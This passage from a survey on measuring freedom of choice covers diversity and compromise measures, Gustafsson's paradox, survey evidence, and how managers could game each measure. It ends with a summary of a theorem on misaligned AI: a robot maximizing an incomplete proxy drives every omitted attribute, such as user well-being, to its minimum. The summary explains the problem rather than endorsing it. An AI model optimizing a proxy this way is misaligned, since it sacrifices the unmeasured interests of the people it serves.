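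To apply this axiom, we need to define the distance from an option to a whole set. The most familiar choice is the distance to the nearest option in the set. Van Hees proves that, with this definition, no ranking satisfies both the no-choice axiom and restricted independence if there are at least four evenly spaced options on a line. Thermostat settings of 18, 20, 22 and 24 °C are enough to produce the contradiction:

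1. {18} and {24} offer the same freedom. Add 22 to both. It is 4 degrees from 18 but only 2 from 24, so {18, 22} offers more freedom than {22, 24}.
2. Now add 20 to both. It is 2 degrees from the nearest setting in each, so {18, 20, 22} offers more than {20, 22, 24}.
3. Start again from {18} and {24}, but add 20 first. It is farther from 24, so {20, 24} offers more than {18, 20}.
4. Now add 22 to both. It is 2 degrees from the nearest setting in each, so {20, 22, 24} offers more than {18, 20, 22}, which contradicts step 2.

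The same problem arises if we use the distance to the farthest option. Both definitions depend on only one member of the set. A weighted mix of the nearest and farthest distances also fails, although the proof requires five evenly spaced options and a stronger axiom.

Adding up the distances to all the options in the set avoids this contradiction but rewards near-duplicates. Suppose a thermostat offers 10 and 30 °C, and we can add either 20 or 9. The distances to the existing settings total 10 + 10 = 20 for the first and 1 + 21 = 22 for the second. So 9 °C counts as the more valuable addition, although it is almost the same as 10. Van Hees tries to exclude such cases by requiring that an option very close to one already in the set never add more freedom than an option well away from all of them. But he proves that no ranking can meet this requirement if the option with the larger total distance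 must always add more. Taking the average distance leads to the same result.

These theorems rule out several ways of repairing Pattanaik and Xu's original axioms, but they don't show that every measure of diversity must fail. Van Hees points to the work of Nehring and Puppe, and to a measure that Martin Weitzman proposed in 1992. Weitzman's measure uses nearest distances but satisfies only a weaker independence axiom.

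Bossert and colleagues give a simple way to calculate how different the options are. We remove the option with the closest neighbor, breaking ties by the next-closest neighbor, and record its distance to the nearest option left. We repeat this until one option remains, then add up the distances. For {0, 15, 30}, we first remove 15 and record a distance of 15. The remaining pair is 30 apart, so the total is 45. For {0, 1, 30}, the total is 1 + 30 = 31. Since {0, 30} scores 30, adding the near-duplicate raises the score by 1, while adding the midpoint raises it by 15.

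That is a sensible result, but Nehring and Puppe object that under Weitzman's measure an option can add more to a large set than to a smaller one. Adding 30 to {15} raises the score from 0 to 15, while adding it to {0, 15} raises the score from 15 to 45, even though the nearest existing option is 15 degrees away in both cases.

### How far a person would have to compromise

Gustafsson (2010), in *Freedom of choice and expected compromise*, doesn't measure how far apart the options are. Instead, he asks how far a person's favorite is likely to be from the nearest option the person can have. Let X contain all n possible options, and let d(x, y) be the distance between x and y. The *expected compromise* of an option set S is

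C(S) = (1/n) Σ min d(x, y), where the sum is over every x in X and the minimum is over the options y in S.

We treat each possible option in turn as the favorite, find its distance to the nearest option in S, and average the distances. A lower average means more freedom.

In Gustafsson's example, an office can be set to any whole number of degrees from 0 to 30 °C. If the choice is between 0 and 1, someone whose favorite is 2 has to compromise by 1 degree, someone whose favorite is 3 by 2 degrees, and so on up to 29 degrees for someone whose favorite is 30. These compromises sum to 1 + 2 + … + 29 = 435. If the choice is between 0 and 30, the compromises rise to 15 degrees in the middle of the scale and fall again, so the sum is 2(1 + … + 14) + 15 = 225. Adding 15 as an option creates two gaps that contribute 2(1 + … + 7) = 56 each, so the sum for {0, 15, 30} is 112. Averaged over the 31 possible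 favorites, the compromises are about 14.0, 7.3 and 3.6 degrees.

The table compares the measures on this scale. Temperatures within one degree of each other count as similar.

| Temperatures offered | Number of options | Groups of similar options | Greatest distance | Weitzman's measure | Summed compromise (lower is freer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {15} | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 240 |
| {0, 1} | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 435 |
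| {0, 30} | 2 | 2 | 30 | 30 | 225 |
| {0, 1, 30} | 3 | 2 | 30 | 31 | 210 |
| {0, 15, 30} | 3 | 3 | 30 | 45 | 112 |

Adding 1 to {0, 30} lowers the summed compromise by 15, while adding 15 lowers it by 113. With finer steps on the scale, the new option's contribution would shrink smoothly to zero as it moved toward an existing option. Adding an option never increases the compromise, and never reduces it by more for a larger set than for a smaller set inside it. Arrow's formula gives the same ranking if every possible option is equally likely to be the favorite and utility falls in proportion to the distance from the favorite.

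The measure avoids the contradictions that van Hees found because it doesn't satisfy his axioms. It violates the no-choice axiom, since {15} has a sum of 240 and {0} has a sum of 465. It also doesn't always favor the more distant of two additions. Adding 30 to {15} gives a sum of 176, but adding 22 gives 168, because 22 is closer to more of the possible favorites.

Giving up the no-choice axiom has awkward consequences. A worker whose office is always at 15 °C has nothing to choose, but ranks as much freer than one who can choose between 0 and 1. Two nearly identical temperatures in the middle of the scale, {14, 15}, also rank as offering as much freedom as its two ends, {0, 30}, because both sets have a sum of 225.

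One defense of the tie is that the average compromise is the same for both sets, but this suggests that expected compromise measures how well a set represents the possible options rather than how much its members differ. The thesis *Measures of Freedom of Choice* treats number, representativeness and diversity as separate conceptions of freedom of choice. People who disagree about {14, 15} and {0, 30} may have different conceptions in mind.

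### Giving better options more weight

So far the measure ignores how good the options are. The sets {18, 20, 22} and {8, 10, 12} both have a sum of 209 because they are mirror images on the scale, but most office workers would find every temperature in the second set too cold. Sen objects that a choice among dreadful options shouldn't count for as much as a choice among excellent ones.

Gustafsson therefore develops a second version that takes the value of the possible options into account. We can give each possible option x a weight w(x), larger for better options, and take a weighted average:

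C(S) = Σ w(x) min d(x, y) / Σ w(x).

Suppose the temperatures from 16 to 24 °C have a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0. The weighted sum of distances is then 8 for {18, 20, 22} and 72 for {8, 10, 12}, and the lower sum means that the comfortable set offers far more freedom. Sets with a single option also differ in freedom, as Sen thought they should, with a sum of 20 for {20} and 90 for {10}.

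The weights also change how much a bad option adds. Without them, adding 0 °C to {18, 20, 22} cuts the sum from 209 to 119, so the option of a freezing office counts as a large gain in freedom. With them, the sum stays at 8. A good option close to existing ones also adds little. Adding 21 °C to the same set lowers the sum from 8 to 7, whereas in a weighted count it would add its full weight even though the worker already has 20 and 22.

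### Who supplies the distances, the possible options and the weights

All of these measures require information that isn't in the option set. Each requires some judgment of how similar the options are, given as a yes or no, a ranking of pairs, a number or a list of attributes. Expected compromise also requires a list of all possible options, while Nehring and Puppe's measure and Gustafsson's second version also require weights.

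Setting the distance between options is harder when they don't come with a scale, as temperatures do. A car without an engine shares most of its parts with a working car. If the distance between them depended only on shared parts, getting the one without an engine would count as a small compromise for someone who wanted a car. To set the distance sensibly, the assessor has to know what people want cars for. This makes it difficult to keep preferences out of the measure altogether, and it supports Sugden's view that any metric of opportunity reflects some idea of what matters.

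Bossert and colleagues suggest that similarity should depend on objective judgment or social norms rather than individual opinions. For example, we could judge how similar two political parties are by comparing their policies on taxes, education, the environment and defense. This works if people agree on which issues are important. But two parties that agree on those four may be far apart on abortion, and a voter who cares mainly about abortion would not call them near-duplicates. Fayard and colleagues instead use individuals' preferences about the diversity of their options. That respects the voter's view, but a person's freedom may then appear to change when only their preferences have changed, as Bob's did.

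The list of possible options matters just as much. On the scale from 0 to 30 °C, {14, 15} and {0, 30} tie. If we count only temperatures from 10 to 20 as possible, the sums are 25 and 135, and {14, 15} offers much more freedom. If we extend the scale to 60, the sums are 1,140 and 690, and {0, 30} offers more. The temperatures available in each office stay the same throughout, so an authority that could choose the scale could also choose which office ranked as freer.

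## Whether a worthless option adds freedom that matters

Measures of freedom disagree about whether adding a clearly inferior option to a set that already holds a good one increases freedom. The cardinality rule, leximax, the lexicographic rules and Sen's pairing method rank the larger set higher, as do most measures of diversity if the new option is different enough from the rest. A weighted count increases only by the option's weight, and the indirect utility rule and effective freedom show no increase.

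This disagreement affects what we should call gaming. If a filthy hospital adds freedom that matters, a manager who puts one on a patient's list has done the patient a small service, and the higher score is correct. If it adds nothing, the manager has only padded the list. A worthless option is dominated whenever the set contains something worth having, so anyone who shows that dominated options add nothing has shown the same for worthless ones. Showing that worthless options add nothing doesn't establish that all dominated options add nothing.

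### Five conditions that can't all be true

Gustafsson argues that the question leads to a contradiction for anyone who thinks freedom of choice has intrinsic value. The argument uses the options of buying insurance, going without it, and getting it free. Rational people may disagree about whether to buy it, because buying reduces future risk while going without saves money now. But any rational person would prefer free insurance to either of these.

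The paradox depends on five conditions. In all of them, "better freedom of choice" means freedom of choice with more intrinsic value, not simply more freedom.

- *Diversity*. If a rational person could prefer either of two options to the other, having both offers better freedom of choice than having only one.
- *Insignificance*. Adding options doesn't improve freedom of choice if the set already contains something that any rational person would prefer to every one of them.
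- *Harmlessness*. Adding options never makes freedom of choice worse.
- *Parity*. No singleton offers better freedom of choice than another singleton.
- *Transitivity*. If A offers at least as good freedom of choice as B, and B at least as good as C, then A offers at least as good freedom of choice as C.

Write b for buying insurance, s for skipping it and f for getting it free. The contradiction takes seven steps:

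1. By harmlessness, {b, s, f} is at least as good as {f}.
2. By insignificance, {b, s, f} is not better than {f}, because any rational person would prefer f to both b and s.
3. From steps 1 and 2, {f} and {b, s, f} are equally good.
4. By harmlessness, {b, s, f} is at least as good as {b, s}.
5. By diversity, {b, s} is better than {b}.
6. By transitivity and steps 3 to 5, {f} is better than {b}.
7. By parity, {f} is not better than {b}, which contradicts step 6.

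Step 6 needs care because the transitivity condition covers only "at least as good". If {b} were at least as good as {f}, it would also be at least as good as {b, s, f}, and therefore at least as good as {b, s}, which step 5 rules out.

The same point applies outside insurance. Sugden gives the example of a dental operation that comes in three versions. One is painful, one has side effects, and one has neither drawback. Patients may reasonably disagree about which of the first two is better, but all should prefer the third.

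Gustafsson finds the last four conditions hard to deny if freedom of choice has intrinsic value, and so rejects diversity. Diversity is the only condition that implies that any two sets differ in the value of the freedom they offer. Without it, we can say that all sets are equal in this respect because none offers intrinsically valuable freedom.

Other rankings avoid the contradiction by giving up a different condition. In the table, each one is interpreted as a ranking of the value of freedom, and the reasonable preferences are assumed to be f > b > s and f > s > b.

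| Ranking | Order of the four sets | Condition it violates |
|---|---|---|
| Cardinality rule | {b, s, f} > {b, s} > {f} = {b} | Insignificance |
| Effective freedom | {b, s, f} = {f} > {b, s} > {b} | Parity |
| Number of options eligible in their own set | {b, s} > {b, s, f} = {f} = {b} | Harmlessness |
| Trivial ranking | {b, s, f} = {b, s} = {f} = {b} | Diversity |

### The earlier theorem about a prisoner

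Jones and Sugden had proved a similar result in 1982. They also assumed that all singletons are equal, but they used a single test for added options. An option improves freedom of choice if and only if a rational person could prefer it to everything already in the set.

In their example, a prisoner serving a short sentence sleeps in a locked cell. One night the prison stops locking the cells, but guards will shoot anyone who steps outside. Adding the option of getting shot to {stay in cell} is not an improvement, because no rational person would prefer getting shot, but adding the option of staying to {get shot} is. If we can compare all these sets, then {stay in cell} offers better freedom of choice than {get shot}, even though each set contains only one option.

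Gustafsson thinks someone who believes freedom is intrinsically valuable could answer this version. The prisoner does gain something from the option of staying, but it may be a better outcome rather than any freedom worth having, because a choice on pain of death is a poor example of freedom. This reply does not work against the insurance paradox, whose diversity condition applies only when a rational person could prefer either option.

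Jones and Sugden thought that the phrase "freedom of choice" covers two ideas: being able to satisfy a wide range of reasonable preferences, and having significant choices to make. Free insurance improves {b, s} on the first idea, because everyone gets something they like better, but makes it worse on the second, because a difficult choice becomes trivial. Each condition sounds right by itself because we switch between the two ideas without noticing. Jones and Sugden did not conclude that freedom of choice lacks intrinsic value.

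Gustafsson replies that the contradiction returns if we combine the two ideas into one overall value. That reply is less secure than the proof. On the first idea, {f} is better than {b}, so an overall value that gives this idea any weight is likely to violate parity. We could exclude the first idea on the grounds that it isn't about freedom of choice, but then we are left with the second, which violates harmlessness. Someone who accepts Jones and Sugden's diagnosis therefore has a reason to reject one of the conditions and need not give up on the value of freedom.

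### What it costs to reject each condition

Anyone who thinks a higher count is valuable in itself has to reject insignificance. Carter's argument from non-specific value supports rejecting it, because even a poor option should bring some of that value. Another argument comes from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who holds that agency, meaning the power to have effects on the world and be responsible for them, is good in itself. Someone who picks the best of ten options exercises more agency than someone who has only that option, because the first person has also turned down nine others.

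In Gustafsson's example, an employer tells an employee that she may keep her salary or take any lower one, with no pressure to accept a cut. Hurka's view implies that her situation has improved because she can now say no to many lower salaries, but this is hard to believe. Hurka can't dismiss the new options as too trivial to count, because a large pay cut would change her life.

Gustafsson also defends insignificance with a two-stage argument. The first stage adds to {f} two free policies that differ from the original only in ways no rational person could care about. This shouldn't improve freedom of choice. The second stage makes both new options worse, so that one becomes insurance with a price and the other becomes no insurance. This shouldn't improve freedom of choice either, so the resulting set, {b, s, f}, is no better than {f}.

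A committed defender of counting will object to the first stage, because they already accept that a red car adds as much freedom as a train. Someone who measures diversity is more likely to object to the second stage, because making the near-duplicates worse also makes them different. Gustafsson answers that only good attributes contribute to valuable diversity. For example, buying insurance provides safety and going without it costs nothing, but free insurance already has both advantages, so the other two options add no valuable diversity to it.

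Defenders of counting can avoid the paradox by claiming only that the count measures how much freedom a person has, not how valuable that freedom is. None of the five conditions applies to such a count, but a higher count is then no longer a reason to add the option.

Sen would reject parity. In one of his examples, you spend a Sunday reading *Cymbeline*, which you chose from among your books. In a second case, someone orders you to read *Cymbeline*, and in a third, someone orders you to read a matinee idol's reminiscences, which you would not have chosen. Sen thinks that both orders reduce your freedom, but that it would be absurd to call you equally unfree under each. Gustafsson replies that neither order leaves you any freedom of choice, so the two can't differ in the value of that freedom. On this reading, Sen means a broader kind of freedom that includes living as one would choose to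 live. That seems right, but then the paradox doesn't threaten the value of this broader freedom.

Rejecting parity also has a drawback. Effective freedom ranks {f} above {b, s}, so an authority that imposes free insurance on everyone counts as providing more freedom than one that lets people decide whether to buy it. This ranking is sensible as a judgment about welfare but odd as one about freedom. Expected compromise also violates parity, but Gustafsson has since abandoned its underlying idea that a set offers more freedom of choice if it serves a wider range of possible preferences.

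Rejecting harmlessness looks worse. Suppose people feel strongly about whether to buy insurance or skip it, and are then offered free insurance that is only slightly better than each person's favorite of those two options. If only options that a rational person might pick contribute to the value of freedom, the offer destroys a valuable choice and brings a tiny benefit in return. People would be better off without the offer, which is a strange thing for a liberal to believe. Sugden has suggested that difficult choices develop a person's faculties, but as Gustafsson points out, that would make such choices instrumentally valuable.

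A follower of Hume might instead deny that reason requires us to prefer anything to anything else. Then no option is dominated, so the insignificance condition never applies and the contradiction disappears. But this leaves no explanation of why a second car with a defective gearbox does not improve a buyer's freedom.

### How 4,902 people judged extra hospitals

Many of these arguments depend on what seems absurd, so it helps to know how the cases seem to people outside the field. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) surveyed 4,902 people in Brazil, China, Colombia, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Portugal, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents read about Mr. Green and Mr. Yellow, who are alike except that their insurance plans let them use different hospitals. Both need the same low-risk operation and four days of recovery in a hospital. The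 quality of surgery is the same everywhere, and each hospital has one percentage score for its staff, excluding doctors, and another for comfort.

Each respondent compared 15 pairs of plans, with one to three hospitals in each plan. For every pair, respondents said which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which man had the best plan, all things considered. They were judging other people's options, as a policymaker does.

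Three comparisons bear directly on insignificance. In each, both plans include a hospital that scores 70 for staff and 90 for comfort, and another that scores 71 and 89. The larger plan adds a third hospital that scores lower than both on staff and comfort. The table gives the percentage of respondents who chose each answer.

| Added hospital (staff, comfort) | Larger plan offers more freedom | Same freedom | Smaller plan offers more freedom | Larger plan is better overall | Equally good | Smaller plan is better overall |
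|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly worse (68, 88) | 66.9 | 24.4 | 8.6 | 40.7 | 44.8 | 14.5 |
| Bad (60, 60) | 63.9 | 25.6 | 10.4 | 35.6 | 45.7 | 18.8 |
| Very bad (20, 30) | 55.2 | 29.9 | 14.9 | 24.6 | 47.7 | 27.6 |

Most respondents thought that adding even the very bad hospital gave the patient more freedom. But only a quarter thought it made the plan better, and slightly more thought it made the plan worse. The quality of the added hospital affected judgments of the whole plan more than judgments of freedom.

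The result was similar in the comparison where number and quality conflicted most sharply. One plan had three mediocre hospitals, and the other had a single hospital far better than any of them. About 69% said that the plan with three hospitals offered more freedom, while 73% said that the plan with the single hospital was better overall.

Ferreira and colleagues worked out how someone using each of 23 rules would answer all 15 comparisons, to find out which rules people were following. They then matched each respondent to the closest rule, allowing for random mistakes. For freedom, 68% of respondents matched a rule based mainly on size, including 38% who matched the cardinality rule. Another 11% matched the indirect utility rule or a related one, and 3% matched a rule based on the preferences a reasonable person might have.

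For the plan as a whole, 37% matched the indirect utility rule or a related rule, 16% matched a rule based on reasonable preferences, and another 16% matched a rule based on size. The indirect utility rule was the most common single rule, but on its own it matched only 14%.

The overall pattern held in every country. After adjusting for factors such as age and education, the estimated share using size to judge freedom ranged from 57% in Japan and China to 81% in Portugal. The fastest quarter of respondents were less likely to count options, so counting was not just a shortcut for people in a hurry. Question order mattered a little. The share matching the cardinality rule was 42% when the question about freedom came first and 34% when the question about the best hospital came first.

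We can also compare the answers with Gustafsson's other conditions, if we read those as conditions on the amount of freedom. As diversity would suggest, 79% of respondents said that adding a hospital that was better on comfort but worse on staff increased freedom. Parity had less support. When one man could use only an (80, 80) hospital and the other only a (60, 60) hospital, 55% said that they were equally free, but 42% agreed with Sen that the man with the better hospital was freer.

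### Whether respondents valued freedom for itself

Ferreira and colleagues inferred whether people value freedom intrinsically from conflicts between freedom and the best option, rather than asking them directly. Suppose a respondent says that one plan offers more freedom, but that the other plan's best hospital is at least as good. If the respondent still calls the freer plan better overall, something other than the best hospital must explain that judgment, and Ferreira and colleagues take the explanation to be freedom.

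On average, respondents faced about seven such conflicts in the 15 comparisons, and they chose the freer plan in 48% of them. Among those who faced at least one conflict, 85% chose the freer plan at least once, and 58% did so three times or more. Some respondents faced a sharper conflict, in which they thought the freer plan's best hospital was strictly worse. About a third of them still preferred the freer plan at least once.

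These figures are strong evidence that people don't judge plans by the best option alone, but weaker evidence that they value a bad option. For the very bad hospital, about 1,660 of the 3,403 relevant answers (49%) passed the test, but only about 1,206 respondents said that the larger plan was better. The other 454 or more must have thought that the *smaller* plan was both freer and better. They may well value freedom for its own sake, but they don't think the very bad hospital adds any.

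Some respondents may also have had practical reasons to prefer the larger plan. Ferreira and colleagues rule out the most obvious one, uncertainty about what the patient will want, because nobody should come to prefer a hospital that is worse on both scores. They also consider whether respondents assumed that a longer list was more likely to include a hospital near the patient, but think this unlikely to explain the answers about the very bad hospital, since few patients would choose it for its location. But even a very bad hospital could be useful if the other two were full, particularly as its surgery was just as good, so it was dominated but not worthless. No respondent had to judge a hospital that was worthless because it had no surgeons.

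### When people put a price on their own menus

People who choose for themselves may be less keen on additional options. Le Lec and Tarroux, two economists who later worked on the hospital survey, report an experiment in *On Attitudes to Choice* (2020). In it, 72 people, nearly all undergraduates, put a price on access to the websites of three French television channels and the newspaper *Le Monde*. They valued each site by itself and every menu that could be made from the four. The computer then picked one of these and a price at random. Participants who had valued the menu above that price chose one site from it and used it for half an hour. Those who had valued it below the price received that amount and spent the half hour in front of a blank screen.

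On average, participants valued a menu at €2.20, about 45 cents less than the best site on it. Two other ways of estimating the value of the best site gave smaller gaps, of 26 and 32 cents. Adding a site that a participant liked less than the best one lowered a menu's value by about 10 cents. About half the participants disliked having more choice, and 25% to 30% liked it.

Random errors in the prices could explain some of the gap. If someone prices several sites slightly wrong, the highest price tends to be too high, which makes the menu look cheap by comparison. But when a site is added to an existing menu, errors have the opposite effect, because a site that seems worse than the best one may really be better. Le Lec and Tarroux found an aversion to choice in both tests.

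A preprint of the paper that Le Lec (2019) included in *Essais en économie expérimentale et comportementale* offers two explanations. Participants may have been afraid of choosing badly later, or they may have valued a menu by roughly averaging the values of its sites instead of thinking about which site they would pick. Both explanations fit the finding that adding a site worth less than the menu lowered the menu's value, while adding one worth more raised it, even if the added site was not the best available.

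The two studies conflict less than they seem to. *Freedom Counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the survey paper, points out that the website users chose their own menus, so a participant who preferred a short menu had not lost any freedom overall. In the survey, an insurance plan limited the options. The price of a menu also reflects everything a person likes and dislikes about it. A low price could mean that participants placed no value on freedom of choice, or that their fear of making a mistake outweighed the value they placed on it. The same fear may explain why 28% of survey respondents preferred the plan without the very bad hospital.

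### What public judgment can settle

Public opinion is good evidence about what people mean by "freedom". Anyone who says that a dominated option obviously adds no freedom has to explain why most respondents in the ten-country survey disagree. Only 3% of respondents judged freedom by what a reasonable person might choose, which also counts against treating eligibility as the ordinary meaning of the word. A government that used eligibility to report its citizens' freedom would first have to explain that standard.

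The survey is less useful for deciding how valuable the added freedom is. The insignificance condition concerns only that value, so the answers about freedom alone don't contradict it. The answers about the best plan are more relevant, but they mix freedom with everything else that makes an insurance plan good. Respondents also answered that question last, just after judging freedom, which Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge may have led them to give freedom more weight.

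Even if most people accepted all five of Gustafsson's conditions, the conditions would still be inconsistent, and people would have to decide which one to give up after seeing what rejecting each one would imply. The survey didn't ask respondents to make that choice. Someone who says that a very bad hospital adds freedom might reconsider after hearing about the employee with the lower salaries, or might decide that the employee is freer after all. Ferreira and colleagues distinguish how people rank option sets from how we should rank them, and offer their results mainly as evidence about which rules the public would accept.

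The small menus also limit the conclusions. Schmidt's *Do we have too much choice?* discusses the Sufficiency View, which holds that more choice matters only up to a certain level. Someone who holds this view could welcome a third hospital but be indifferent to a thirtieth, much as a capped count stops rising once it reaches the cap. No plan in the survey had more than three hospitals, so we can't tell from the answers whether respondents think this way. Studies of choice overload use larger menus, but they address whether people choose well and feel satisfied afterward.

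Ferreira and colleagues conclude that governments have a reason to enlarge small option sets even if nobody chooses differently. They mention the British National Health Service, which has let patients choose from between one and five hospitals at various times. The strength of the case depends on which option is added. When a plan with one good hospital gained a second that was better for comfort but worse for staff, 60% of respondents called the larger plan better overall, compared with 25% when the added hospital was the very bad one.

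## How an optimizer would raise each measure

A government that decides to enlarge people's option sets has to assign someone to do it, and it will probably use one of these measures to score their work. Nobody designed the measures for this purpose. Foster assumes that people choose from a "naturally occurring set of options", but a manager whose pay depends on the measure can design the set to get a higher score.

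### What 100 units of effort will buy

Suppose a manager has 100 units of effort to spend on a town whose only health care is a first-aid post. A good hospital takes 20 units and has a weight of 10. A poor clinic takes 1 unit and has a weight of 1. Listing an option again under a new name takes 0.1 units. We score only what the manager adds.

Under the cardinality rule, the manager can score 5 by building hospitals, 100 by opening clinics, or 1,000 by listing the first-aid post under 1,000 new names. Each new name raises the score as much as a hospital does and costs 1/200 as much.

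Splitting one option into many can be even easier. Ten two-way choices, such as which of two doors to use and whether to have a bed by the window, turn one hospital into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 options. Every entry is something a patient can really choose, so checking the list for false entries won't reveal the splitting. Basteck and Lojkine merge outcomes that a person is sure to regard as equal, but a manager could get around this by giving each copy a feature that somebody might care about, such as a free mug in a different color.

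A weighted count rewards copying even more if each copy keeps the weight of its original. The manager builds one good hospital, lists it 800 more times and scores 8,010. If an auditor strikes out the copies, the manager still opens clinics, because 100 clinics score 100 and five hospitals score only 50. A clinic adds 1 to the score per unit of effort and a hospital adds 0.5, so the manager does better with clinics until their weight falls below 0.5. Weighting can therefore get rid of worthless options, but the manager may replace them with barely useful ones.

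The table gives the manager's best plan under several rules.

| Rule | Best plan if copies count | Best plan if an auditor removes copies |
|---|---|---|
| Cardinality rule | 1,000 copies | 100 clinics |
| Weighted count | 1 hospital and 800 copies of it | 100 clinics |
| Count capped at ten | 10 copies, for 1 unit | 10 clinics, for 10 units |
| Indirect utility rule | 1 hospital, for 20 units | 1 hospital, for 20 units |
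| Utility-first rule | 1 hospital and 800 copies | 1 hospital and 80 clinics |
| Leximax | 1 hospital and 800 copies of it | 5 hospitals |

For the capped count and the indirect utility rule, the table shows the cheapest way to reach the top score. Under the capped count, four hospitals and six clinics would also reach the cap of ten, for 86 units. A manager who cares only about the score has no reason to prefer either this plan or ten clinics, but one who can keep the savings will open ten clinics. Under the indirect utility rule, the town gets one good hospital, and spending the other 80 units would not raise the score.

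Leximax does surprisingly well once the copies are gone, because it compares options from the best down. But it also lets a slightly better first option outweigh almost any loss among the others. If a hospital with a weight of 10.1 cost all 100 units, the manager would build it instead of five hospitals with a weight of 10 each.

### Changing what people want

If the score depends on preferences, the manager can raise it by changing the patients' preferences instead of the hospitals. Suppose a publicity campaign costs 2 units and persuades the town that a poor clinic is as good as a hospital. Under the indirect utility rule, the campaign and one clinic together cost 3 units and achieve the score that used to cost 20. Under the weighted count, the campaign leaves enough for 98 clinics, each with a weight of 10, and the score rises from 100 to 980.

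Foster calls this *preference manipulation* and distinguishes it from *agenda manipulation*, which means removing options before the person chooses. An optimizer can combine them. In Costella's example, Bob comes to prefer farming after the government bans medical schools. If he gave medicine a weight of 10 before the ban and gives farming a weight of 10 after it, the indirect utility rule gives him the same score both times. A government that wanted to save money without lowering the score could close the schools and wait for people like Bob to adapt.

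Costella's own test would detect the ban, because it counts any career that at least one of Bob's concerns favors over his best option. But an optimizer could exploit that too, by giving people new concerns. Once patients care a little about wallpaper, the clinic with the nicest wallpaper starts to count, even if the hospital is better by every other standard they hold.

Forbidding every change of preference would be too strict, because patients who learn that a clinic has excellent surgeons may rightly come to prefer it. A truthful leaflet and a dishonest campaign could produce the same rankings, so we need to know how the preferences changed as well as what they are now.

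### Options that win on something trivial

A measure that counts only eligible options, meaning those a reasonable person might choose, seems harder to game, but this depends largely on how the assessor decides what is reasonable. Under Binder's procedure, an option is eligible unless another option does at least as well on all of the person's values and better on at least one. Two trivial values are then enough to make any number of options eligible.

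Suppose the manager opens 100 clinics without surgeons. The first has 1 parking space and 100 lunch dishes, the second has 2 parking spaces and 99 dishes, and so on up to 100 parking spaces and 1 dish. Clinics with more parking have shorter menus, so none beats another on both. If patients care even slightly about parking and lunch, all 100 are eligible. A real hospital would make a clinic ineligible only if the hospital also matched or beat the clinic's parking and menu. The procedure doesn't weight values by importance, which protects unusual tastes but also lets lunch count as much as surgery.

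If a measure uses a fixed list of reasonable preferences, the manager would try to influence what goes on the list. Adding preferences makes more options eligible. Under effective freedom, removing preferences that are expensive to satisfy makes it easier for a small set to match a large one. Arrow's formula also needs a probability for each preference, so a manager could raise the score of a bowl with one apple by making guests more likely to want apples, without adding any fruit.

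### Extreme options and altered distances

Measures of diversity discourage exact copies. But if we count groups of similar options, the manager can raise the count by making each option just different enough to start a new group. For example, if temperatures within one degree count as similar, thermostat settings 1.1 degrees apart give 28 groups between 0 and 30 °C.

Measures based on the greatest distance between options are easier to exploit. One bizarre option, even a dreadful one, can bring the score close to its maximum, and adding an ordinary hospital will then not raise it.

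Nehring and Puppe's measure adds up the weights of all the attributes that at least one option in the set has. A manager could raise the measure by opening one clinic that has a surgeon but no operating room and another that has an operating room but no surgeon. Both attributes count, although nobody can have an operation. The assessor can fix this case by giving the combination its own weight, but has to think of the combination first.

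Expected compromise is the average distance from each possible favorite to the nearest available option. Adding near-duplicates, or a remote option that suits hardly anyone, barely improves the score. The manager would improve it more by changing the inputs, for example by shortening the list of possible favorites to exclude temperatures far from the available settings. If the manager also controls the weights, putting all the weight on the available settings reduces the average compromise to zero, the best possible score.

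Adding dominated options doesn't raise volume, and Fayard and colleagues prove that the same is true of their weighted version. But an optimizer that maximizes plain volume can still put effort into the wrong things. Suppose a point of health takes 10 units of resources and a point of mobility takes 1. With 100 units, the single option with the largest area has 5 points of health and 50 of mobility, for an area of 250. Someone who cares mainly about health would prefer 9 and 10, which has an area of only 90. Carter's measure of physical movement has a similar weakness, since the easiest way to raise it may be to open a large stretch of empty desert.

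| Measure | Cheapest manipulation | Input to keep out of the optimizer's hands |
|---|---|---|
| Cardinality rule | Split one option into many | How we divide options |
| Capped count | Fill the cap with copies or poor options | How we divide options, and the cap |
| Weighted count | Copy a good option, or buy whatever has the most weight per unit of effort | How we divide options, and the weights |
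| Indirect utility rule | Persuade the person to like a cheap option | The person's preferences |
| Costella's self-expressive value | Give the person a minor concern that favors each poor option | The person's concerns |
| Eligibility and effective freedom | Build options that each win on something trivial, or edit the list | The values or preferences that count as reasonable |
| Arrow's formula | Make cheap tastes more likely | The probabilities and utilities |
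| Groups of similar options | Make options just different enough | The line between similar and dissimilar |
| Greatest distance | Add one extreme option | The distances, and what may count as an option |
| Weighted attributes | Spread the attributes over useless options | The list of attributes and their weights |
| Expected compromise | Shrink the domain or move weight to what is already on offer | The domain, distances and weights |
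| Volume | Extend whichever scale is cheap | The choice of scales and any weights |
| Physical extent | Open cheap empty space | Which space and movement count |

Protecting these inputs stops the manager from rewriting the measure, but it does not address the clinics without surgeons, which are real additions to the set.

### A theorem about objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general account of why this happens. Its model describes the world by a list of attributes that a person cares about, each with a lowest possible value. The person's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute, but resources are limited, so at some point more of one means less of another. A robot maximizes a *proxy*, a continuous objective that rises with every attribute it includes but leaves out at least one.

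Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest possible value. If an unmentioned attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute, and improve its score, so the state would not be final.

In their example, a recommendation system affects ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The best plan sets each at 5, for a utility of 20. If the system maximizes only the sum of the first two and none can fall below zero, it sets those two at about 7.1 and the others at zero, for a utility of about 14.1.

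That is worse than the best plan but not a disaster. The second theorem gives the conditions for disaster:

- For any level of utility, the states that are affordable and at least that good form a *compact* set. Roughly, if we keep pushing the world in any one direction, it eventually becomes either unaffordable or worse than that level.
- The minimum of an unmentioned attribute is low enough.

If the first condition, compactness, holds, then for any level of utility, however low, a low enough minimum guarantees that the robot eventually brings the person down to that level or below. Without compactness there is no such guarantee. Diminishing returns make compactness more likely. It holds, for example, if utility and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, the cost of another unit never falls toward zero, and the utility gained per unit of cost keeps falling toward zero as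 an attribute grows.

### Whether the theorem covers option counts

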